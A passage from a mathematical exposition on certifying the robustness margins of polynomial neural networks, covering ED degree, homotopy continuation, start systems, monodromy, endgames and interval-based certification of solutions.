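### From a hyperbola to two lines

Alexandr and colleagues show how a small change in the weights of the worked example lowers its ED degree. They change the hidden biases from (0, 1) to (1, 2) and the output biases from (2, 1) to (1, 1). The score difference f₁ − f₂ then factors:

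(x₂ − 2x₁ − 1)(4x₁ + 3x₂ + 3).

The boundary is now two lines that cross at (−0.6, −0.2), and the ED degree is 2. The two critical points are the feet of the perpendiculars from ξ to the lines.

The change in the output biases produces the lines. With two inputs and two hidden units, the boundary is α₁u² + α₂v² + β₀ = 0, where u and v are the inputs to the hidden units and β₀ is the difference between the output biases. Here β₀ becomes zero, and u² − v² factors as (u − v)(u + v), which gives the two lines. The change in the hidden biases only moves their crossing point from (−0.4, 0.2) to (−0.6, −0.2).

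A short calculation gives det M = β₀ · det A for this architecture, so M is singular whenever A is. The boundary can therefore never be a parabola, which would need a singular A and a nonsingular M. A parabola requires at least three hidden units, although Alexandr and colleagues include it among the cases for this network.

They give the crossing point as the entire discriminant of the two lines, because the feet of the perpendiculars from a test point to the lines coincide only when the test point is there. Joița and colleagues use two other definitions for the same boundary. Under one, the discriminant is empty, and under the other, it includes the two lines through the crossing point perpendicular to the boundary lines. If a test point ξ is on one of these perpendiculars, one of its two feet is the crossing point, which the definition of the ED degree excludes because the boundary is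 singular there. Excluding it doesn't change the margin, because the other boundary line is closer unless ξ is the crossing point.

### Training for a lower ED degree

Since the ED degree depends on the weights, Alexandr and colleagues suggest training networks to lower it. They add a multiple of (det M)² to the training loss, which encourages a singular boundary. They demonstrate this on XOR, a standard toy problem in which the class depends on whether x₁ and x₂ have the same sign. With a penalty coefficient of 0.1, the boundary moves towards the two lines x₁x₂ = 0, and they report that the ED degree falls from 4 to 2.

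XOR is a favourable test because its natural boundary is a pair of crossing lines. Alexandr and colleagues show the boundaries with and without the penalty, but they report no accuracy figures and do not test the penalty on a larger problem.

The saving is also small. For a generic network with one squaring layer, making M singular lowers the ED degree from 2n to 2n − 2. That halves the count for two inputs but only reduces it from 16 to 14 for eight. Even this saving has little practical value, because the one-variable method described earlier finds the margin of such a network without computing all the critical points.

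The trade-off is that the network is considerably less flexible. If A is invertible and M is singular, the boundary is a cone with its tip at the centre m, where the gradient of B is zero. Moving outwards from m in a fixed direction multiplies B by a positive factor without changing its sign. The class that a two-class network assigns therefore depends only on the direction from m, so the network cannot separate the inside of an ellipse from the outside.

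Another weakness of the penalty is that training can lower it without changing the boundary. Halving all the output weights and biases leaves every prediction unchanged but, with two inputs, reduces det M to an eighth and the penalty to a sixty-fourth, although the classification loss usually pushes the scores to be larger in magnitude. Dividing det M by a suitable power of the norm of M would remove this effect of scaling.

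A small penalty does not guarantee a lower ED degree either, because the ED degree drops only when det M is exactly zero. For example, the boundary x₁x₂ = η with a small positive η still has four critical points for the test point (1, 1). Two of them lie close to the origin, and their multipliers are about ±1/√η, or near ±1,000 for η = 10⁻⁶. A solver still has four solutions to find, and the two near the origin are now harder to compute accurately.

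We can fix this after training by subtracting B(m) from the difference between the output biases. Since det M = B(m) · det A when A is invertible, the subtraction makes M exactly singular. It can also alter predictions, so we need to recheck the network's accuracy. The change creates a singular point on the boundary, which a verifier has to handle separately.

A larger reduction requires a different kind of structure. If all the eigenvalues of A are equal, the boundary is a sphere and the ED degree is 2 for any number of inputs, but a sphere is even less flexible than a cone. Rydell and Horobet construct a surface of degree 10 in three dimensions. Their computations indicate an ED degree of 12, compared with 910 for a generic surface of that degree. They find its critical points in under a hundredth of a second by using the surface's structure, while solving the standard equations takes more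 than 45 minutes. They designed this surface for the purpose, and it is unclear whether a trained network could have such a boundary and still classify well.

Such savings would be most useful for cubic and deeper networks, where the generic counts are large. Applying the penalty there requires a description of the weights that lower the ED degree, and Alexandr and colleagues leave finding one as an open problem. Until this problem is solved, making the first layer narrower than the input is more reliable, because it lowers the count for generic weights without a penalty or an exact condition on the weights.

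## Finding every solution by homotopy continuation

Knowing how many critical points a boundary has does not locate any of them. Homotopy continuation finds them by starting from another system, G, whose solutions we already know, and deforming it gradually into the critical system F while following each solution as it moves. Alexandr and colleagues use the deformation

H(z, t) = γ(1 − t)G(z) + tF(z),

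where z = (x, λ) contains all the unknowns, t runs from 0 to 1, and γ is a random complex number. At t = 0 the equation H = 0 has the solutions of G, and at t = 1 it has those of F. (By tradition this constant has the same letter as the robustness margin. In this section γ always means the constant.)

The whole computation for one test point has five steps:

1. Evaluate the network at ξ to find its class c.
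2. For each rival class, write the critical system F and choose a start system G.
3. Follow every solution of G from t = 0 to t = 1.
4. Discard the endpoints that are not real, and compute the distance from ξ to the rest.
5. Take the smallest distance over all the rivals as the margin.

If a rival has no real endpoints, no real input ties it with c, so it does not limit the margin. When the question is only whether the network is robust at a given radius ε, the solver can stop at the first real endpoint closer than ε, because that endpoint refutes robustness. Certifying robustness can take much more work, because it requires tracking every path for every rival.

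### Why γ has to be complex

Suppose G = x² − 1, with solutions 1 and −1, and F = x² + 1, with solutions i and −i. With γ = 1, the equation H = 0 becomes

x² = 1 − 2t.

The two solutions move towards each other along the real line, merge at zero when t = 1/2, and separate along the imaginary axis. At the merging point ∂H/∂x is zero, so the direction of motion is undefined and the solver can't determine which solution continues up and which continues down.

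With γ = i, the equation becomes

x² = (−t + i(1 − t)) / (t + i(1 − t)).

The numerator and denominator have the same absolute value, so x stays on the unit circle. The solution that starts at 1 makes a quarter turn to i, passing (1 + i)/√2 at t = 1/2. The other solution moves from −1 to −i and is always on the opposite side of the circle, so the two never meet.

In this example, every non-real γ works and every real γ fails. If γ is positive, the solutions merge at t = γ/(1 + γ), and if it is negative, they both go to infinity before t reaches 1. In general, dividing H by t turns the equation into F + sG = 0, where s = γ(1 − t)/t. For a suitable G, only finitely many complex values of s make solutions merge or go to infinity. As t increases, s moves towards the origin along the ray through γ. Only finitely many directions of γ therefore fail, and a random γ avoids them with probability one.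 *On the Euclidean Distance Degree of Quadratic Two-Neuron Neural Networks* (2025) multiplies F, rather than G, by γ, which is equivalent because multiplying H by a constant does not change its solutions.

This also explains why the method finds every isolated solution of F. If F has an isolated solution, H has a solution close to it when t is slightly below 1. As t decreases to 0, that solution never merges with another or escapes to infinity, so it reaches a solution of G. Every isolated solution of F is therefore at the end of some path. This guarantee holds for the exact paths, but a numerical solver can still lose one.

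### Following one path

Alexandr and colleagues illustrate the method with the cubic

F = x³ − 4x² + 8x − 8,

whose solutions are 2 and 1 ± √3i. The start system is G = x³ − 1, whose solutions are 1 and −1/2 ± (√3/2)i. For this pair γ = 1 happens to be safe, because the three solutions stay distinct throughout, and it keeps the arithmetic real on the path that starts at 1. The deformation is then

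H(x, t) = x³ − 4tx² + 8tx − 1 − 7t.

Since H stays at zero along the path, its total derivative with respect to t is zero as well. This gives the speed of the solution:

dx/dt = −(∂H/∂t) / (∂H/∂x) = (4x² − 8x + 7) / (3x² − 8tx + 8t).

At x = 1 and t = 0, the speed is 1. An Euler prediction moves in a straight line at the current speed, so a step of 0.1 in t gives x = 1.1. The solver then holds t at 0.1 and corrects x with Newton's method, which repeatedly subtracts H/(∂H/∂x) from x.

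| Stage | x | H(x, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Euler prediction | 1.1 | 0.027 |
| First Newton correction | 1.09239 | 0.00017 |
| Second Newton correction | 1.09235 | about 7 × 10⁻⁹ |

From there the solver predicts again. The path passes x ≈ 1.418 at t = 0.5 and reaches 2 at t = 1. A single Euler step of length 1 would also land on 2, but only by coincidence. The other two paths lead from −0.5 ± 0.866i to 1 ± 1.732i.

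The critical system works the same way with n + 1 unknowns. Instead of dividing by ∂H/∂x, the solver solves linear equations with the Jacobian of H, which contains the second derivatives of B. For one hidden layer with activation tᵈ, the matrix of second derivatives is

d(d − 1) Σⱼ αⱼ(wⱼ·x + βⱼ)ᵈ⁻² wⱼwⱼᵀ,

so the solver can compute it directly from the weights. Deeper networks also allow evaluation layer by layer, without expanding the polynomial. This is worth doing, because a polynomial of degree 9 in eight inputs, which two cubic layers produce, can have 24,310 coefficients.

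If Newton's method doesn't converge within a few iterations, the solver shortens the step and tries again. After several successes, it lengthens the step. If the step is too long, the prediction can land closer to a neighbouring path, and Newton's method then converges to the wrong solution without any sign of failure.

A better predictor allows longer steps. *Certifying Galois/monodromy Actions via Homotopy Graphs* (2026) describes predictors ranging from one that leaves the point where it is to a Hermite predictor, which builds a higher-order approximation of the path. Its procedure also refines each point to high accuracy before moving on, because a more accurate point allows a longer next step.

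### Paths that diverge or end together

A random γ keeps the paths smooth only before t = 1. At t = 1 the system is F itself, which the network and the test point determine. *Homotopy Iterators* (2025) gives an example in which F has three fewer solutions than G. One path goes to infinity, one ends at the same point as another path, and one approaches a solution that is not isolated.

Divergence is normal when G has more solutions than F. For the ellipse in the first section, a start system with Bézout's number of solutions has eight paths, of which four lead to the critical points and four diverge. Solvers need a test for divergence because they would otherwise keep taking steps along a diverging path. A simple limit on the size of the coordinates isn't enough, since a low limit would discard the two critical points with multipliers near ±1,000 on the nearly singular boundary x₁x₂ = 10⁻⁶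 in the previous section.

At special test points, some paths end at the same solution, and Newton's method converges slowly there. For the hyperbola and ξ = (−2, 0), two of the four paths end at the double critical point (−0.8, 0.4). On the equation (z − ½)² = 0, which also has a double solution, each Newton iteration only halves the error.

Solvers therefore stop shortly before the end and estimate the endpoint from nearby points on the path, a procedure called an endgame. Cobian, Hauenstein and Wampler (2026), in *Spiral Endgames for Computing Singular Endpoints of Homotopy Paths*, explain the options with F = (z − ½)² and G = z² − 1. When the remaining distance τ = 1 − t is small, the two solutions are on opposite sides of ½, each about 0.87√τ away. Following them directly to within 10⁻⁶ of the endpoint would require τ to be about 10⁻¹², where the Jacobian is almost singular.

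The Cauchy endgame instead moves τ around a small circle in the complex plane. After one turn, √τ has changed sign, so the solution has moved to the other solution's starting position. After two turns, it is back where it started, and the average of its positions along the way is ½. The number of turns needed to return, here two, is called the winding number. In this example, the method works if the circle's radius is below about 0.59.

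The power series endgame keeps τ real and extrapolates from a sequence of points that approach the end of the path. It takes less computation because it can reuse old points when it adds a new one. However, it becomes unreliable when the winding number is high. Cobian and colleagues propose sampling along a spiral, which combines some of the efficiency of real samples with some of the accuracy of sampling on a circle.

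Both the circle and the spiral also let the solver skip some paths. A path with winding number 2 passes through the second solution on its way round. Following that solution back to t = 0 identifies the other start point that leads to the same endpoint, so the solver doesn't need to track the path from there. The skipped path still counts toward the total, because the number of paths that end at an isolated solution equals its multiplicity, which is 2 at (−2, 0).

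### Start systems and the number of paths

The choice of G determines how many paths the solver follows. For a network with eight inputs, one cubic layer of at least eight units, and one rival class, the boundary has 765 critical points.

The simplest choice is a total-degree start, which replaces each equation with one of the same degree that we can solve by hand. All nine equations of the critical system have degree 3, so G can consist of xᵢ³ = 1 for each input and λ³ = 1. Each unknown can then be any of the three cube roots of 1, so the solver has 3⁹ = 19,683 paths to follow. Fewer than 4% of these paths lead to a critical point.

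We can do better by treating x and λ as separate groups. Each of the eight equations x − ξ = λ∇B has degree 2 in x and degree 1 in λ, so a matching start equation is a product of two linear factors in x and one linear factor in λ. The start equation for B = 0 is a product of three linear factors in x. We solve this start system by picking one factor from each equation and setting it to zero. The factor in λ must come from exactly one of the eight equations, since there is one λ to determine. This gives 8 · 2⁷ · 3 = 3,072 solutions.

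Moving the multiplier to the other side helps even more. Breiding, Sottile and Woodcock (2020), in *Euclidean distance degree and mixed volume*, use the equivalent of

∇B = ρ(x − ξ), B = 0,

where ρ = 1/λ. With a cubic activation the first eight equations now have degree 2, and only B has degree 3. A total-degree start can use xᵢ² = 1 and ρ³ = 1, which has 2⁸ · 3 = 768 solutions, three more than the boundary has critical points. The change loses nothing, because λ can be zero only if ξ is on the boundary itself. It even gains something. At a point where the boundary crosses itself, ∇B is zero and the new equations hold with ρ = 0, so the solver can also find candidates that the original system misses. They are multiple solutions and need an endgame.

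| Start system for one cubic layer | Number of paths | 8 inputs | 6 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total degree, x − ξ = λ∇B | 3ⁿ⁺¹ | 19,683 | 2,187 |
| x and λ in separate groups | 3n · 2ⁿ⁻¹ | 3,072 | 576 |
| Total degree, ∇B = ρ(x − ξ) | 3 · 2ⁿ | 768 | 192 |
| Polyhedral | 3(2ⁿ − 1) | 765 | 189 |

The rearrangement is less effective for deeper networks. With two cubic layers and eight inputs, it reduces the number of paths from 387 million to 151 million, but there are only 21.6 million critical points. For a single squaring layer, the rearranged equations still have degree 2, so the number of paths doesn't change. Using separate groups instead gives 2n paths, which is the exact number of critical points.

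### Polyhedral start systems

A polyhedral start uses the list of monomials that occur in each equation as well as the degrees. Lindberg, Monin and Rose (2023), in *A polyhedral homotopy algorithm for computing critical points of polynomial programs*, show the idea on x³ − x² + 2x − 1 = 0. They multiply each term by a power of t:

t²x³ − tx² + 2t³x − 1 = 0.

When t is very small, two terms balance at each solution and the others are negligible. The first two terms balance at x ≈ 1/t, and the second and last balance at x ≈ ±i/√t. Tracking these three starting points as t increases to 1 gives the three roots.

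For a system, the number of such starting points is the mixed volume of the equations, which we compute from their Newton polytopes. The Newton polytope of an equation is the smallest convex shape containing its monomials, each plotted as a point whose coordinates are its exponents. With one equation in one unknown, this shape is an interval, and the mixed volume is its length, the difference between the highest and lowest exponents.

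Breiding and colleagues prove that the ED degree is at most the mixed volume of the rearranged critical system if B has a constant term, and that the two are equal for almost all choices of the coefficients of B. The equality does not follow from the classical theorem on mixed volumes, because that theorem assumes that every equation has independent coefficients, while in the critical system the same coefficients appear in B and in all its derivatives. When equality holds, every path leads to a critical point and no two paths end at the same one.

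One of their examples is the curve x₁²x₂² − 3x₁² − 3x₂² + 5 = 0. A generic curve of degree 4 has 16 critical points, but this one has only 12, and a polyhedral start also has 12 paths. For the test point (0.025, 0.2), all 12 critical points are real.

A trained network meets the condition on the constant term, because its output biases supply one. The condition on the coefficients is harder to meet, because the weights do not allow every combination of coefficients. With one hidden layer of at least n units, the boundary still has as many critical points as a generic surface of its degree, so a polyhedral start is optimal. With narrower layers, it has fewer. For the network with three inputs, hidden widths 3 and 2, and squaring activations, the boundary has 36 critical points, but a polyhedral start has 52 paths, so 16 are wasted.

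Constructing the start system is also hard, since computing a mixed volume is #P-hard. Lindberg and colleagues tested this by minimising a linear function, instead of a distance, on quadratic surfaces. Each problem has only two critical points, but a standard polyhedral solver could not construct a start system for problems with 70 or more variables. Their own start system, derived by hand for linear functions, found both points in a few seconds, but it doesn't apply to distances.

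For one cubic layer, the rearranged total-degree start is the sensible choice. It needs no preparation and follows only three extra paths.

### Removing irrelevant directions first

If the first layer has fewer units than inputs, the solver should remove the directions that don't affect the output before it builds a start system. For example, when the cubic layer has six units and eight inputs, the boundary has 189 critical points. Without this step, each weight vector generally involves all eight inputs, so the expanded polynomial contains every monomial of degree up to 3 and the polyhedral start has 765 paths, as many as for a wide layer. The rearranged total-degree start has 768.

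The remedy is a standard matrix computation. Write the six weight vectors as the columns of an 8 × 6 matrix and compute its QR factorisation. This produces a matrix Q with six perpendicular columns of length 1 that span the same directions. Replace the test point with Qᵀξ and each weight vector wⱼ with Qᵀwⱼ, and leave the biases and the output layer unchanged. The new network has six inputs and the same margin. If y is its nearest boundary point, then the nearest point of the original boundary is

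x = ξ + Q(y − Qᵀξ).

A polyhedral start for the reduced system has exactly 189 paths, and the rearranged total-degree start has 192. With ten classes, checking all nine rivals takes 1,701 polyhedral paths instead of 6,885.

### Monodromy

Attention layers have far fewer critical points than the bound computed from their monomials. For generic weights, the boundary polynomial of the attention layer described earlier contains a constant and the cube of every input. Those terms alone raise the mixed volume to the number of critical points for a generic cubic surface. With two tokens of five numbers each, a polyhedral start therefore has 3,069 paths, but the boundary has at most 1,155 critical points in the experiments. Alexandr and colleagues note that the many divergent paths cause numerical instability, which can make the solver lose valid solutions.

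They instead use monodromy, which starts from one known solution and finds the others by moving the system's parameters around closed loops. For example, the equation x² = a has the solution x = 1 when a = 1. As a moves once around the unit circle, x moves at half the angular speed, so when a returns to 1, x has reached −1, the other solution of the original equation.

Finding the first solution of a critical system is easy if we can choose the test point afterwards. Alexandr and colleagues pick x₀, λ₀ and the weights at random, set an output bias so that B(x₀) = 0, and define

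ξ₀ = x₀ − λ₀∇B(x₀).

Then x₀ is a critical point for ξ₀ by construction. For example, suppose we choose x₀ = (1, 0) and λ₀ = 0.1 for the hyperbola network. At x₀ we have v² − u² = 15, so we change the bias difference from −1 to −15. The gradient is (22, 4), so ξ₀ = (−1.2, −0.4). In practice the random numbers are complex.

The solver next moves the weights and the test point around a loop, checks whether the solution has changed, and repeats this with new loops and all the solutions found so far. Each new loop can at most double the number of known solutions, so finding 1,155 solutions from one seed takes at least 11 loops. No paths run to infinity on generic loops. The solver stops when several loops in a row produce nothing new, a heuristic that doesn't prove the list is complete.

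Loops can reach every solution because of how the seed is constructed. Each choice of x₀, λ₀ and the remaining weights determines exactly one bias difference and one test point, so all combinations of a network, a test point and a critical point form a single connected family. Suitable loops then connect any two critical points.

This argument depends on including the weights in the loops, because a critical point can never leave its piece of the boundary if only the test point moves. For example, if the boundary were two crossing lines, the solver would find the foot of the perpendicular on only one of the lines.

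### From one test point to many

Once the solver has all the critical points for one test point ξ₀, it can use them as the start for another. It moves the test point along

ξ(t) = (1 − t)ξ₀ + tξ₁

and follows the known solutions. The number of paths is then the ED degree, whatever start system the first solve used. The first solve can be slow, because its result serves for every later test point.

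Alexandr and colleagues used this to draw the maps of the attention layer described in the previous section. Each map takes 255,000 paths, 17 per test point. Solving each critical system from a total-degree start would take 3⁵ = 243 paths per test point, or 3.6 million per map.

The first test point should be complex, for the same reason that γ is. On the axis of the hyperbola example, a straight route from (1, 0) to (−3, 0) passes through (−2, 0), where two critical points merge. Lindberg and colleagues prove that a straight route from almost any complex starting point reaches all the isolated solutions of a given target. Alexandr and colleagues describe a real base point for their maps, so their straight routes cross the discriminant whenever the number of real critical points changes. The solver may fail if one of its steps lands too close to the crossing.

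The homotopy can vary the weights as well as the test point. In a network with one hidden layer, the score differences for two rival classes have the same hidden units and differ only in the output weights and biases, so the solutions for one rival can serve as the start for the next. They can also serve as the start for another network of the same architecture, so each architecture needs only one slow solve. With ten classes, eight inputs and a wide cubic layer, 1,000 test points need about 6.9 million paths, compared with 177 million if each system starts from the original total-degree system.

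A verifier that follows only the nearest point as the test point moves can report too large a margin, because another critical point can become the nearest one along the way. *Approximating Continuous Motions of Geometric Constraint Systems* (2026) follows only the nearest point for mechanical structures, where a point moves near a surface and the solver keeps projecting it back. The method provably finds the nearest point if the moving point stays close enough to the surface, but test points for a classifier can be far from the boundary.

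### Software

Alexandr and colleagues have published their verification code, which builds on HomotopyContinuation.jl, a Julia package that Paul Breiding and Sascha Timme introduced in 2018. The user declares the unknowns and parameters and enters the equations. The package can construct a polyhedral start, adapts the step length, runs endgames and detects paths that go to infinity. It also includes a monodromy solver and can track solutions from one set of parameters to another.

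The package does not detect that the equations come from a neural network, so the user has to rearrange the multiplier and remove irrelevant directions. Both changes take a few lines of code and can reduce the number of paths by a larger factor than faster hardware would reduce the running time.

Bertini, PHCpack and HOM4PS are established alternatives, and the algebra system Macaulay2 has its own package for homotopy continuation. MiNuS is a C++ framework designed for speed on small systems that have to be solved many times. Verification with a fixed architecture also involves solving one family of equations for many sets of parameters.

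Paths are independent, so a solver can distribute them over processor cores or several machines. Graphics processors (GPUs) are harder to use well because they are most efficient when many calculations run in lockstep, and some paths need many more steps than others. In 2022, Chien and co-authors demonstrated a GPU tracker for small systems from computer vision, where the same equations recur with different data. This approach would also suit batches of test points for one network, although difficult paths may still need a slower, higher-precision solver.

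## Checking that the result is a proof

A single real boundary point proves an upper bound on the robustness margin γ. If two scores tie at a point 0.9 from ξ, the margin is at most 0.9, and anyone can confirm this by running the network at that point. A certificate requires a lower bound, meaning that no boundary point lies closer than a given radius. If the solver misses the nearest critical point, it returns the distance to a farther one, and the certificate can be false.

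Missing a candidate is therefore worse than including a false one, because it can make the verifier unsound. A false candidate can only lower the computed margin, so the verifier stays sound but may fail to certify a robust input. The verifier should keep any candidate it can't rule out.

Alexandr and colleagues' published algorithm starts with an infinite margin, lowers it whenever it finds a nearer real endpoint, and certifies the radius ε if the final margin exceeds ε. It never checks whether its list of endpoints is complete. If every path failed, the list would be empty and the algorithm would certify any radius. An infinite margin is sometimes correct, because some classes never tie, but a verifier should report one only after ruling out the failures described below.

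An adversarial attack is a quick first check. If the solver misses the nearest critical point of the hyperbola network and returns 1.748, a straight-line search from ξ = (1, 0) reveals the error by reaching the boundary at a distance of 0.947. But if the attack finds nothing closer than the solver's answer, both methods may have missed the nearest point. Testing with planted counterexamples has the same limitation.

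### Certifying one solution

A homotopy solver returns approximate numbers, and a point that nearly satisfies the equations need not be close to a real solution. For example, the equation t² + 10⁻¹² = 0 almost holds at t = 0 but has no real solution.

Smale's alpha theory, which dates from the 1980s, uses the derivatives at a single point to prove that Newton's method will converge from there. For one equation p(μ) = 0, it needs two numbers:

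β = |p(μ) / p′(μ)|

κ = the largest value of |p⁽ᵏ⁾(μ) / (k! p′(μ))|^(1/(k−1)) for k ≥ 2.

Here β is the length of the next Newton step, and κ measures the influence of the higher derivatives. If α = βκ is below about 0.1577, there is a true solution within 2β of μ, and Newton's method converges to it quadratically, so the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each step. For a system, multiplication by the inverse of the Jacobian replaces division by p′.

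We can try this on the quartic from the hyperbola network,

p(μ) = μ⁴ + 2μ³ − 6μ² − 22μ − 14.

At μ = −1, p is 1 and p′ is −8, so β = 1/8. The second, third and fourth derivatives give the values 3/4, 1/2 and 1/2. κ is the largest of these, 3/4, so α = βκ = 3/32, or about 0.094. This proves that the quartic has a root between −1.25 and −0.75. The root is real because Newton's method produces only real numbers when it starts from a real number. This root, −0.885, gives the margin.

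At μ = 0, α is about 0.227 and the test fails, although Newton's method started there also converges to −0.885. A failed test therefore doesn't rule out convergence. The usual response is to take a few more Newton steps and repeat the test.

*alphaCertified* (Hauenstein and Sottile, 2010) describes a program that applies this theory to polynomial systems. Because κ is hard to compute exactly, the program uses an upper bound for it, which makes the test somewhat stricter than necessary. When the program uses exact rational arithmetic, its certificates are mathematical proofs.

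The program can also prove that two approximations belong to different solutions by checking that they are more than 2(β₁ + β₂) apart, because each true solution lies within 2β of its approximation. At μ = 3, the quartic has β = 1/104 and α ≈ 0.006. The approximations −1 and 3 are 4 apart, far more than the required 0.27.

### Certifying with intervals

Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. The sum of [1, 2] and [3, 5] is [4, 7], and a computer rounds the lower end down and the upper end up, so the result always contains the true value. Krawczyk's method uses this to prove that a box contains a solution. For a box I around an approximate solution z, it computes

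K(I) = z − Y·F(z) + (1 − Y·J(I))(I − z),

where J(I) encloses the Jacobian over the whole box, Y is an approximate inverse of the Jacobian at z, and 1 is the identity matrix.

If K(I) lies inside I, the box I contains a solution of F = 0. This is because K(I) contains every value of the map z − Y·F(z) on the box, so the map sends the box into itself. By Brouwer's theorem, the map then has a fixed point in the box, which is a solution. If √2 times the norm of 1 − Y·J(I) is also below 1, the map brings points closer together, so the box contains only one solution.

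For the quartic, take I = [−1, −0.8], z = −0.9 and Y = −0.1. Over this interval, the slope p′ lies between −12.56 and −6.04, so 1 − Y·p′ lies between −0.26 and 0.40. With p(−0.9) ≈ 0.138, the formula gives

K(I) ≈ [−0.926, −0.846],

which is inside I. Both conditions hold, so the interval contains exactly one root. The corresponding critical points are between 0.87 and 0.94 from ξ. If no other real critical point is closer, this proves a margin of at least 0.87, and a second application of the formula would bring the bound closer to the true 0.901.

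Breiding, Rose and Timme (2020), in *Certifying zeros of polynomial systems using interval arithmetic*, built this test into HomotopyContinuation.jl, the package that Alexandr and colleagues use. Its `certify` function takes a list of approximate solutions and returns non-overlapping boxes that each contain exactly one true solution. It switches to higher precision when ordinary floating-point numbers are not precise enough. In one geometry problem, it certified 3,264 real solutions in under three seconds, while alphaCertified had taken more than 36 hours. The survey *Numerical Nonlinear Algebra* (2023) describes Krawczyk's method as typically the more efficient of the two.

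The way a formula is written affects the result, because the distributive law does not hold for intervals. If x = [−1, 0], y = 1 and z = [0, 1], then (x + y)z is [0, 1], but xz + yz is [−1, 1]. Longer formulas tend to give wider intervals, which is another reason to evaluate a network layer by layer instead of expanding its polynomial.

Both tests require an invertible Jacobian at the solution, so neither can certify a double solution such as the one at (−2, 0) in the hyperbola network. For such solutions, *The NumericalCertification package in Macaulay2* (2022) uses deflation, which replaces the system with a related one. For verification, it is usually easier to move the test point slightly.

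### Deciding which solutions are real

Alexandr and colleagues keep an endpoint if its imaginary part is below a chosen tolerance. Setting the tolerance too small is more dangerous than setting it too large, because the solver can then discard a real critical point due to rounding and report too large a margin.

Krawczyk boxes can prove whether a solution is real, without relying on the tolerance. If the conjugate of K(I) lies inside I, then I contains both the solution and its complex conjugate, which also solves the system. Since I contains only one solution, the two are equal and the solution is real. If the imaginary part of some coordinate is nonzero throughout I, the solution is not real.

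Some boxes satisfy neither condition. More precision usually determines whether the solution is real, but certification does not always require knowing this. The verifier can treat an undecided solution as real and compute the range of distances from ξ to the real parts of the points in its box. If the whole range is above ε, the solution cannot invalidate the certificate.

### Proving that none are missing

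A solver loses a solution if it stops following a path too early, or if a step lands on a neighbouring path and two paths then end at the same solution. Often the only sign is a wrong count. An earlier study of mechanical linkage design had reported 92,736 solutions for a system with 22 unknowns. Breiding, Rose and Timme found and certified 92,752, so the earlier study had missed at least sixteen.

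Conjugation provides a partial check. Every non-real solution should have its conjugate in the list, and if the conjugate is missing, we can add it without solving anything. This can't recover a missing real solution, and only real solutions matter for the margin. But if the total number of solutions should be odd and the list has an even number of real ones, at least one real solution is missing.

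Certified boxes prove a lower bound on the number of solutions. If they match a proven upper bound, no isolated solution is missing. In their work on mixed volumes, Breiding and colleagues turn this into a complete procedure for distance problems:

1. Compute the mixed volume of the critical system, which is an upper bound on the number of critical points.
2. Certify that many distinct solutions.
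3. Prove for each one whether it is real.
4. Enclose the distance to each real solution in an interval.

If one distance interval lies entirely below all the others, its box contains the nearest point. To certify robustness, it is enough that every distance interval lies above ε, even if we can't tell which critical point is nearest.

For a network with eight inputs and one cubic layer of at least eight units, there are at most 765 solutions for each rival. If the solver returns 765 certified distinct solutions, the list is complete even if some paths jumped, because the proof depends only on the finished list. If it returns 764, the verifier should run again with a new random constant or smaller steps and combine the two lists.

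Most deep networks of intermediate width have no such sharp bound. For a network with three inputs, hidden widths 3 and 2, and squaring activations, Alexandr and colleagues found 36 critical points numerically, while the proven upper bound is 52. Certifying all 36 proves that at least 36 exist, but there could be up to 16 more. Attention layers have a similar gap.

A count of 36 at every test point is good evidence, but the same systematic error could affect every run. By the Parameter Continuation Theorem of Morgan and Sommese, no choice of weights and test point has more isolated solutions than the generic number. A single proof that this number is 36 would therefore show that 36 certified solutions are a complete list for any network with this architecture.

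### The trace test

The trace test can detect missing solutions without knowing how many there should be. Its original form concerns a curve and a moving line. Leykin, Rodriguez and Sottile (2016), in *Trace test*, illustrate it with the curve x³ + y³ = 3xy, which most lines meet in three complex points. Substituting the line y = (x + t)/2 gives

9x³ + (3t − 12)x² + (3t² − 12t)x + t³ = 0.

The sum of the three roots is (12 − 3t)/9, so it changes at a constant rate as the line moves. This happens because the second coefficient of a cubic curve's equation has degree at most 1 in t. Leykin and colleagues prove that, for an irreducible curve in general position, the sum over a set of points changes at a constant rate only if the set is complete.

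Critical systems need a more general test, because changing a network's weights and the test point is not like moving a line. *Using monodromy to statistically estimate the number of solutions* (2020) describes a test that varies the unknowns and parameters together and applies the straight-line criterion to a larger set of points. This test can replace monodromy's heuristic stopping rule.

Another version changes a single coefficient. The sum of all the solutions is then a ratio of two polynomials in that coefficient. *Restricted monodromy containing transpositions* (2026) gives an algorithm that computes the sum of the known solutions for several values of the coefficient and checks whether a ratio of the expected degrees fits these sums. Under the paper's assumptions, the check passes if and only if the set of known solutions is complete.

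The hyperbola network shows how this works. Adding s to the difference between its output biases changes the quartic to

(1 − s)μ⁴ + 2(1 − s)μ³ + (s − 6)μ² + (2s − 22)μ − (14 + s) = 0.

The first two coefficients change by the same factor, so the four roots add up to −2 for every s other than 1. If the solver has lost the root 2.990, the other three add up to −4.99 at s = 0 and −4.31 at s = −1. Their sum is not constant, so the three roots fail the test.

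The test can fail when solutions come in pairs z and −z, because each pair adds up to zero and the sum is zero even when whole pairs are missing. *Sparse trace tests* (2022) gives this symmetry as a case in which its tests cannot detect an incomplete set. A squaring network without hidden biases has this symmetry when the test point is the origin, because x and −x receive the same scores. Moving the test point off the origin breaks the symmetry.

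The theorems behind the trace test are exact, but an ordinary implementation checks the sums only up to rounding error and relies on the solver to follow the solutions correctly. A passed test is therefore strong numerical evidence, but a proof requires rigorous error bounds for the whole calculation.

### Certified path tracking

An ordinary tracker uses a few numerical checks to test whether a step was small enough. A certified tracker encloses the path in a region that contains exactly one solution for each value of t, so it cannot jump to a neighbouring path. It can compute this region with alpha theory or Krawczyk's method.

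This takes more computation than certifying the endpoints alone, because each step needs its own proof. *A priori bounds for certified Krawczyk homotopy tracking* (Lee, 2025) gives the first complexity analysis of the Krawczyk version. Its bound on the number of steps depends on a weighted length of the path. Choosing the step length in advance reduces the overhead of interval arithmetic.

Certified tracking proves which endpoint belongs to which start point. It proves that the list of solutions is complete only if the list of start points is complete and the tracker accounts for every path. This is difficult when paths diverge or end at a singular solution, because the Jacobian becomes singular in the limit. Certified tracking works best when all the solutions at one generic test point are known and the tracker follows them to another test point. When there is a sharp upper bound on the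 number of solutions, it is simpler to certify the endpoints and count them.

### Boundaries with a sharp point

A complete list of critical points can still omit the nearest boundary point if the boundary isn't smooth there. We can check this by hand in the following example, which is not from the paper by Alexandr and colleagues.

Take a network with two inputs and the score difference

B(x) = x₂² − x₁³.

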